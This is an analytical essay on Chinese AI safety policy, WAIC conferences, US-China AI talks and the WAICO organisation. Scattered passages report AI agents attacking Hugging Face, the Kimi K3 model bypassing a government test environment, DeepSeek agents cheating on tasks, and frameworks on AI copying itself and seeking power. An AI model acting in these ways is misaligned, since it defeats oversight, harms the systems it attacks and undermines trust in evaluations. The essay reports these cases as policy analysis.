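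Chen Jining announced the Shanghai Declaration at WAIC 2024, according to Concordia AI. It called on countries to develop AI while keeping it safe, reliable, controllable and fair, which are familiar terms in Chinese policy. A safety framework released two months later under the guidance of China's internet regulator was more specific. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters timeline in The Straits Times, identifies the framework as the first to include an explicit loss-of-control scenario. The framework does not rule out that a future AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power.

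The most visible change at WAIC in 2025 was a new plenary on safety, which CnAISDA organised. The three main forums of 2024 had covered governance, industry and science, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025). At the new plenary, Yu Xiaohui warned that people could misuse advanced AI in areas such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Yu heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a standards think tank, so the warning probably carried more weight with Chinese developers than one from a visitor.

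WAIC also released the Global AI Governance Action Plan, with 13 proposals. Its safety measures include shared testing platforms whose results other countries would recognise, a system for exchanging information about threats, and more research on interpreting models. But the plan came from WAIC rather than the central government, and Concordia AI could find no agency responsible for carrying it out. The conference released it on the day of Hinton's keynote, so the drafters must have finished before he spoke. The new governance centre described in the Shanghai government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) must also have been planned before his speech.

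Chinese companies also revised their voluntary commitments at the plenary. They didn't change the first five, which cover matters such as safety teams, testing and data security. The sixth, originally a promise to advance research on frontier safety, now includes preventing risks in "frontier fields" and assessing how people might abuse AI in high-risk settings. It no longer mentions agents or robots, and it doesn't define the frontier risks. The companies added a seventh commitment, to take part in international discussions.

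Concordia AI found five new signatories alongside the original 17, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that DeepSeek, one of the 17, was absent from the second round. The two sources may be describing different lists, though either way DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer of 2025, did not visibly renew its promise.

### Xi's speech and the Qiushi essay

In the longer safety passage of his speech, the second of his four main points, Xi asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI would always stay under human control. Most of this was old. In April 2025, three months before Hinton arrived, Xi asked for the same systems of monitoring, warning and response at the Politburo session where Zheng lectured, according to Xinhua. The requirement of human control goes back at least to the norms of 2021.

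The phrase "loss of control" and the distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" were newer. Rebecca Arcesati of Germany's Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically in AI. He had used the term in January, at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. Arcesati thought the "inherent" risks might include flaws in how developers design models. But "control" in Chinese AI policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and she was not convinced that China's leaders worried about alignment as foreign safety researchers understand it.

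Xi used the new phrase near the end, after offering developing countries training places and weather-warning systems. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), the official summary, keeps the line about human control and drops the one about losing it. If Xi had added the phrase mainly to impress foreigners, the diplomats would probably have repeated it. (A summary has to drop something, so this is only weak evidence.)

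In the 16 November issue of *Qiushi*, an author signing as Qing Yuan went further, writing that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unexpected goals and could even threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs also acknowledges that the essay may reflect the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy, and that some Chinese readers take the term for "explosion" to mean a looser "burst".

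The warning is one sentence in a long essay, and it follows warnings about deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan's remedies are mild by comparison. Qing Yuan wanted red lines and permanent human control, but thought countries should start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief, public health and climate warnings. The essay relies heavily on Xi's WAIC speech and mentions no foreign scientist. It also blames "individual countries" for export controls that split the AI industry. Eleven days later the journal's website republished the section on dangers with the sentence about human survival intact, so the editors evidently stood by it.

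### What the count of forums can show

Concordia AI counted 15 forums on AI safety and governance at WAIC in 2024 and 16 in 2025. No comparable count for 2026 seems to be available, though Sixth Tone found the subject prominent throughout that year's conference.

The two figures show that interest held steady. An increase of one forum, among more than a hundred, could mean only that one more organisation hosted a session. The count also treats governance and safety as a single category, so a session on rules for AI-generated content might count as much as one on AI systems that deceive their testers. It also doesn't show who attended, which matters more for policy than the number of sessions.

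The number of forums is even less useful for measuring foreign influence. We have no figure from before Altman's 2023 speech for comparison, and the organisers had settled the 2025 programme before Hinton arrived, so any forums his visit inspired would have first appeared in 2026.

### Did foreign scientists persuade officials?

Thome observes that WAIC has tended to reflect policies that Shanghai and Beijing had already adopted. A foreigner's warning on its main stage may therefore result from official concern as well as cause it. Good evidence that the visitors changed anything would be ideas distinctly theirs in Chinese documents written after their visits.

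Hinton's distinctive proposals were to make AI benevolent and to share the techniques for doing so through national institutes. Xi and Qing Yuan both insist on permanent human control, which Hinton thinks is unrealistic. Altman had asked for verifiable trust. The action plan's mutually recognised tests come closest to this, but no one is publicly in charge of them.

Chinese officials' use of the phrase "red lines" for AI is weak evidence of foreign influence. They had long used it for other limits, such as the minimum area of farmland, and Concordia AI records that Li Qiang applied it to human control of AI in January 2024, two months before the IDAIS scientists met in Beijing.

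The case for foreign influence is stronger for 2024 than for 2025. The scientists in Beijing wanted to ban AI that copies itself or seeks power, and six months later the safety framework described AI that does both. But the group included leading Chinese scientists, and researchers had written about power-seeking AI for years, so the drafters could have found the idea without the foreign visitors.

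The expanded framework of September 2025, published about seven weeks after Hinton's visit, added a sudden leap in AI's intelligence to the scenario. An expert commentary later published on the regulator's website referred to threats to human survival. Hinton's visit could have influenced the framework, but committees rarely rewrite a national framework in seven weeks. The added leap is also closer to Zheng's July warning about systems that run their own training than to any idea particular to Hinton.

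Hinton does appear in one party outlet. On 24 July 2026 Qiushi's website published a commentary by Zhong Yan on who should take the blame if AI gets out of control. Zhong cited Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent estimate from WAIC 2025 as evidence that many specialists take the danger seriously, then cited Musk's warnings and Yann LeCun's view that such fears are exaggerated. But Zhong opened with the OpenAI agents that had just broken into Hugging Face, and used the incident to argue that the United States regulates AI too loosely. Hinton's estimate only added support to a point Zhong had already made with the incident.

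Western models may have worried Beijing more than visiting Western speakers did. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American systems, including Anthropic's Mythos, could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure.

### Chinese scientists and Chinese models

Chinese scientists had better access to the leadership. Zheng's lecture is the closest thing to a documented route from a scientist to Xi, because phrases from the account of the session reappear in the 2026 speech. But the lecture is not public, and Concordia AI noted that Zheng had not spoken publicly about frontier safety before WAIC 2025. He may have warned the Politburo about loss of control or talked mostly about industry, and officials could have written the phrases without his help.

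Other experts work through institutes and the press. Logogram uses Sheehan's term "world of ideas" for the circles where people frame a question before officials decide it. After WAIC 2026, Xue Lan of Tsinghua discussed AI's risks at length with People's Daily, according to Pekingnology (2026). Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing has developed a set of tests that includes catastrophic and existential risks.

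CAICT may be the most useful example, because two of its employees signed the Shanghai Consensus and it also manages the companies' safety commitments. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that CAICT now lists "alignment resistance" among the risks of frontier models. The experts had got the problem into a report, but the revised commitments that companies sign did not define frontier risks.

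Chinese and foreign influence are also hard to separate. If Andrew Yao refines an argument in discussion with Hinton or Bengio at an IDAIS meeting and later takes it to a ministry, both sides deserve some credit, and the dates of documents don't show how much each contributed.

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, explains the change differently. She wrote in the DigiChina collection that while Chinese models lagged, decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought regulating applications was enough. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, she argued, Beijing has more reason to address the danger. It also wants to lead and to win foreign markets, which is easier if it shares the concerns of the people it is trying to convince. Lu noted that Xi gave safety a prominent place in the speech, whereas Chinese leaders had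 usually left it until the end or mentioned it in passing.

If Lu is right, official attention should grow as Chinese models improve, and new rules should fall mainly on the strongest ones. The timing of Xi's speech fits, since the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its powerful Kimi K3 model around the opening of WAIC. In August the model bypassed a British government institute's test environment, which gave Beijing a domestic example of the problem. The 2024 framework fits less well, because it described AI escaping control four months before DeepSeek made Chinese models famous. Lu leaves open whether the new posture is strategic or opportunistic.

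The explanation about Chinese scientists probably applies to the specialists, who wrote loss of control into technical guidance while Chinese models were still behind, and Lu's to the top leaders, who took up the phrase when those models had nearly caught up. This is roughly what Haas's theory of expert communities would predict. The foreign visitors may have encouraged the specialists, but nothing in the documents suggests that policy would be different if Hinton had not visited.

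Better evidence would include the text of Zheng's lecture, successive drafts of the 2025 framework, or an account by an official who changed their mind after meeting Hinton. Governments usually keep such records secret for decades, so the question may not be answered soon.

### Two accounts of the 2026 conference

Paul Triolo and Alvin Wang Graylin attended WAIC 2026 and described different impressions of it in a collection by Graylin and colleagues.

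Triolo saw a "major evolution in thinking" since the year before. The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, had more often referred to public order, but he thought it was beginning to include loss of control and dangerous capabilities. A leading safety researcher joked to him that Xi's comments on the subject "could have been written by me". Triolo argued that China had built a network rather than a single AI safety institute, so foreigners who kept asking where the institute was had been asking the wrong question. Shanghai AI Laboratory does much of the engineering for testing models, while institutes in Beijing define which risks to test for. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (2026) describes one product of this network, a closed evening session on frontier safety and critical infrastructure that CnAISDA held during WAIC.

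Graylin found that Chinese labs generally treat safety as compliance with government rules, which they already consider burdensome. His contacts close to the regulators defined safety as security and control of information, so that AI does not produce politically sensitive content. They paid little attention to AI-assisted weapons, and loss of control was "largely absent" from the labs' priorities. He advised Americans to propose cooperation against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks, because proposals about runaway systems were unlikely to succeed.

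The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different people. Triolo wrote mainly about researchers and evaluators, while Graylin emphasised commercial labs and regulators. Graylin acknowledges that loss of control is gaining attention in some safety institutions, and Triolo acknowledges that there is little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory can demand access to another company's model before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve one. The laboratory also develops models, so it would be testing its competitors' work. Evaluators can therefore change their minds without changing what commercial labs have to do.

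Regulators can likewise write about AI escaping human control while spending most of their time on content. The safety frameworks are guidance, whereas the rules on what chatbots may produce are binding. When the authorities began building a national safety benchmark in July 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the concerns were data leaks and hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. The agent guidelines of May 2026 are a partial exception. They name "operational loss of control" as a risk and call for developers to get better at noticing and stopping improper behaviour by agents.

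Both observers can cite officials' statements from September. Rao reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) that Chen Yixin's essay listed six main risks, including one to the security of the political regime. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing is more immediately afraid of people using AI to tear society apart than of rogue agents. The broadcaster CNA (2026) says Chinese policymakers mostly see AI as powerful but governable. A government with that view can plan for loss of control and still see no reason to slow AI development.

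The best evidence of real change would come from the labs, and some has begun to appear. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that developers' safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, much as Graylin would have expected. By October its newsletters were covering a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of one leading Chinese model, and DeepSeek's efforts to stop its agents from cheating on their tasks. These steps are modest, and the companies could have taken them for commercial reasons.

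Binding rules would be a stronger sign of a change in policy. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. In August Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. If the resulting law lets outside evaluators test a company's strongest model and delay its release, the change Triolo saw among researchers will have spread to the labs Graylin visited.

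## Did the visits lead to talks or raise China's standing?

IDAIS is the clearest example of talks that followed a conference appearance. Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao helped convene it four months after their discussion at the 2023 BAAI conference, though the timing doesn't prove that the conference led to it. The group was still meeting in 2026.

### Meetings around the conferences

Other meetings happened in Shanghai because the participants were already there for WAIC, which is why Concordia AI describes the conference as a hub for workshops and policy dialogues. Its own 2025 workshop on early warning and crisis coordination drew people from companies, universities, think tanks and international organisations in Asia, Europe and the Americas. The hosts could have held it elsewhere, but WAIC made it cheaper and easier. The government supports CnAISDA, so officials had a better chance of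 hearing what participants concluded at the network's closed session on critical infrastructure in 2026.

The best-documented contact involving companies took place outside China, in private talks in Geneva that began in July 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened them. Such meetings usually take months to arrange, so planning had probably begun before Altman appeared on screen in Beijing.

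The American labs mostly avoided WAIC in 2026, but by then Western companies had other places to discuss AI with foreign governments. On 8 July, nine days before WAIC opened in Shanghai, a new UN-backed commission on AI held its first meeting at a summit in Geneva. Brookings lists Jack Clark of Anthropic and James Manyika of Google among the commission's members, alongside several heads of state. At the same summit CAICT, a Chinese standards think tank and leading evaluator of AI models, invited organisations worldwide to pool their testing methods.

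Companies can also depend on each other without talking. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, an American model refused to help with the defence, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model. Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance and wrote part of the collection by Graylin and colleagues, cites the episode as evidence that the two countries' interests in AI are not simply opposed.

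Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology, gave a keynote at the BAAI conference the day before Altman's address, and five months later he led China's delegation to the government summit at Bletchley Park. According to a news report that CSIS translated, he said in his keynote that he expected new forms of AI, including "superintelligence", to become more valuable and more disruptive, and he ended by asking for international cooperation and open sharing.

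Wu spoke in Beijing and went to Britain because AI was part of his job at the ministry, so his two roles don't show that Altman or Hinton influenced him. The British government also had to invite China before anyone could go, and it had its own reasons for doing so.

### The government talks of 2026

The idea of official talks had been publicly raised around Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, but the governments settled the terms in September. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York to prepare for Xi's state visit. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that this discussion was part of their trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called it the two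 countries' first dialogue on AI, although their officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024.

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments then announced that they would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, prints the American and Chinese wording together. The two versions are almost identical, though the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese version put it in November.

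The two governments used different names for the technology. The Trump administration prefers "super intelligence", or SI, to "artificial intelligence", and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed on the new term. The Chinese statement used "AI" throughout, as did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). This disagreement is small, but the two governments will have to agree on much harder definitions for an incident channel.

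A Chinese account published on 2 October gives the best idea of what Beijing wanted to discuss next. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, quoted people close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that time had been very short in September, so the two countries had left specific problems for November. Yuyuan Tantian is a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, so its view of the agenda probably reflects official thinking. It listed three subjects:

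- The two sides should decide what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control.
- They should settle which incidents a country must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it doesn't.
- They should place the talks in a wider framework in which China participates fully and more countries have a voice.

China's foreign ministry said less. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked when the first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the responsible department, Wallstreetcn reported.

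In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the United States wanted the dialogue to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the countries to compare good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping people in charge of them. But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the public statements left out who would staff the incident channel and what would follow an alert.

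Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. He said in one sentence that people should take part in "any military decisions" the technology makes, but in another he limited the rule to a "major military operation". The difference is large, since a drone that picks its own target makes a military decision without launching a major operation. Even the narrower version goes further than Biden and Xi's agreement in November 2024 that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

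Competition continued in the same week. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. In the interview covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent defended the restrictions and said American labs had to keep their lead. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold the technology back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

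As of early December 2026, the United States and China have agreed to a dialogue, an incident channel and a principle about military decisions, but have published few details. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Gilad Abiri (2026) suggested on 24 November that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. According to Caixin's caption, the governments still had the next round scheduled for November, but it is unclear whether it took place before the month ended. Trump and Xi should see each other again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

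### Did contacts between experts help?

The governments' agenda looks a good deal like what experts had been discussing in and around the conferences.

| Idea | Where experts had discussed it | Position of the governments in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning the other side about an AI emergency | Workshop beside WAIC 2025 | Agreed to set up a channel |
| Common categories for incidents, and thresholds for urgency | Session at WAIC 2026 | On the Chinese list of subjects for November |
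| Comparing tests of advanced models | Concordia AI's forum at WAIC 2024 | Bessent expected an exchange of good practice |
| Red lines that other countries can verify | IDAIS meetings in Venice and Shanghai | Not in the September wording on AI |

Supporters of conference visits predicted that new official talks would go better than the mismatched ones in Geneva in 2024. At the September talks, both sides arrived with compatible aims and left with nearly the same text.

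A simpler explanation for the compatible aims, however, is that both governments sent the economic officials who were already negotiating tariffs with each other. The American choice also followed from domestic policy. An executive order of June 2026 put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of a voluntary scheme under which developers show the government their strongest models before release. The government's technical standards institute, whose staff would be the natural counterparts of Chinese evaluators, has only a consultative role.

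Incidents may also have mattered more than workshops. Officials who had never heard of IDAIS could have thought of a hotline after the Hugging Face attack, or after Kimi K3 bypassed a British test environment, because the United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963. ChinaTechNews reports that prominent people in technology and politics had called for stricter AI regulation for weeks before the announcement. If scientists did influence the American position, they may well have done so through such appeals at home rather than through lectures in Shanghai.

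Verifiable red lines, the missing item in the table, are also the most distinctive. The IDAIS scientists had spent two years asking for them, whereas many people could have suggested a warning channel. It is impossible to tell from the September text whether the governments consulted the scientists and accepted only their easier proposals, or never consulted them.

People who took part in unofficial talks have been modest about their influence. Yuyuan Tantian interviewed core participants in Track II dialogue, along with a former OpenAI engineer and the Californian state senator Jerry McNerney. The interviews left it more optimistic about cooperation than it had been a few months earlier, but it did not credit any of them with bringing the governments together. McNerney thought the federal government might move slowly and that California could build trust first. Steven Kelly writes of testing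 ideas in China before the May summit but does not say that officials used them.

Alvin Wang Graylin's conversations at WAIC 2026 suggest how experts might still be useful. Several people told him, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for evaluating AI safety modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, an example Altman had also used in Beijing in 2023. A session on cooperation drew instead on private international law, which lets countries with different legal systems deal with each other without adopting the same laws. Under this approach, each country could keep its own AI rules and recognise the other's test results. These proposals are specific enough for officials to use. But the same people doubted that the United States would keep its agreements, and Graylin thinks Washington lacks the officials to run such an arrangement and the political support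 to sustain it.

The two governments could settle much of this question by publishing the names of their delegates and advisers. If several had attended IDAIS or the 2025 workshop, the case for influence would be much stronger. The governments' definition of a reportable incident will be a better test. If it closely matches a draft from one of the workshops, particularly in its odd details, the experts probably influenced it. If officials later say that they took the idea from the Hugging Face attack or from nuclear hotlines, the conferences will deserve little credit.

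### An AI organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai

China's standing in AI depends on more than its relations with Washington. Its most ambitious attempt to raise that standing is WAICO, a global AI cooperation organisation that Premier Li Qiang proposed when he opened WAIC on 26 July 2025. The proposal had few details, but state media said the organisation was meant to help countries innovate together, narrow the gap between countries with and without AI, and coordinate how governments manage the technology. At the ministers' meeting that week, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu invited other countries to help design it.

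Xi promoted the plan later that year at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit, and the United States skipped the leaders' part of that meeting. On 16 July 2026, the day before WAIC opened, 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. WAICO is an independent body outside the UN, but it bases itself on the principles of the UN Charter.

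Reported founders include Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Venezuela, Pakistan, Laos, Serbia, Kazakhstan, Brazil and Indonesia. No major Western democracy signed. Two other international AI efforts met within the previous month, and Brookings' account of them provides a comparison for the number 29.

| Initiative | Led by | Who belongs | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | China | 29 founding countries | AI training, infrastructure and cooperation, mainly for developing countries |
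| Pax Silica | United States | 24 signatories, including the European Union | Secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | United Nations | All 193 member states | Discussion of AI's benefits, risks and oversight |

China has therefore gathered a respectable group, but the United States has one of similar size with richer members. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and is also a reported founder of WAICO, so signing the Shanghai agreement evidently doesn't require a country to take China's side. The signatures are also little guide to what WAICO will do, since it had not yet published a substantial programme of work when Graylin wrote about it.

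Graylin describes two views of WAICO. On the competitive view, China wants to set technical standards and make poorer countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees on anything binding, and the absence of the main Western democracies suits Beijing. On the complementary view, WAICO offers much the same help that Guterres wants to provide through a UN fund for skills, data and affordable computing, so the two could work together. Graylin thinks the competitive view is right about China's intentions and the complementary view is right about what WAICO would provide. He recommends that Western countries take part as observers instead of leaving developing countries to deal with China alone.

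### Did the famous guests help WAICO?

Critics of the visits would expect Hinton and the others to have made WAICO more attractive. The People's Daily clearly tried to use a Western scientist this way when it quoted Yoshua Bengio in a commentary endorsing the organisation. But persuading a government to sign a treaty is harder than writing a commentary.

The timing does not support the critics. Li announced the plan on the morning of Hinton's keynote, so Hinton cannot have inspired it. The founding came a year later, and the countries signed before any guest at that year's conference had spoken. Hinton, Musk and Schmidt, the best-known Western visitors, were all absent that year, so China evidently did not need them in Shanghai to complete the agreement.

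The visitors may still have made a difference. Governments must have negotiated the agreement during the preceding year, when memories of the 2025 conference were fresh. Other eminent scientists also came in 2026, including Richard Sutton and Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. A stricter test would need a year with no prominent Western guests, which WAIC has not had recently.

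The membership gives a stronger reason for doubt. Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela have long had poor relations with Washington and good ones with Beijing, so a Canadian professor's lecture was unlikely to affect their decision to join. Western scientists' prestige should matter most to Western governments, but the major ones did not join. Brazil and Indonesia are more interesting cases because they are large democracies that deal with both the United States and China.

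Aid is a better explanation for countries like these. In the UN consultations, governments had put building their own capacity ahead of safety, and China has offered what they asked for. At WAIC 2026 Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years, along with AI cooperation centres for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the African Union. The training alone is modest. If all the places went to WAICO's 28 other founders, each would get about 36 a year. Governments may be counting on further aid, such as data centres or cheap access to computing, or they may see little to lose by joining.

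China's open models have probably done more for its general reputation than for WAICO. According to Loke, Beijing presents openness as an answer to an "AI Iron Curtain" and Chinese models as a cheap and reliable option for developers everywhere. Graylin found that Chinese labs earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. But a programmer in Indonesia can download Kimi K3 whether or not the country belongs to WAICO. The advantage may also shrink if Beijing imposes the export controls on advanced models that it was considering in July.

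American policy has helped China too. The United States missed the leaders' meeting where Xi promoted WAICO, and sent a White House adviser to the UN dialogue, where its message was about economic growth and adopting AI. Cameron Kerry of Brookings argued in July that the Trump administration had damaged its own hopes of exporting American AI by embargoing Anthropic's latest models. Loke argues more broadly that Washington focuses so heavily on staying ahead that it is losing on cost, access and goodwill. This explanation can be taken too far. Ten new partners, including Germany and the European Union, joined Pax Silica in June, and the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, compared with China's 15 per cent.

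The talks with Trump may have raised China's standing more than any of the guests did. A state visit and a joint dialogue on AI show other governments that Washington regards China as the one country it must deal with on the subject. Guterres's presence at the signing also helped WAICO more than a Nobel laureate's would have, since smaller countries might otherwise have worried about undermining the UN.

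Western speakers probably matter most to other scientists. Having Sutton as co-chair gives researchers some reason to take WAIC's new research conference seriously, but a finance minister deciding whether to join WAICO has no similar reason to care who gave the keynote.

If the founding countries' parliaments debate membership, or their officials publish the advice they received, we could see whether anyone mentioned the conference's guests or only training and investment. Graylin is watching for a member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, to apply for observer status, and that country's reasons would be especially informative. The research conference could also publish how many papers it receives from abroad each year. If that number fell sharply after Sutton left, while the deadlines and prizes stayed the same, it would be good evidence that his name had mattered to scientists.
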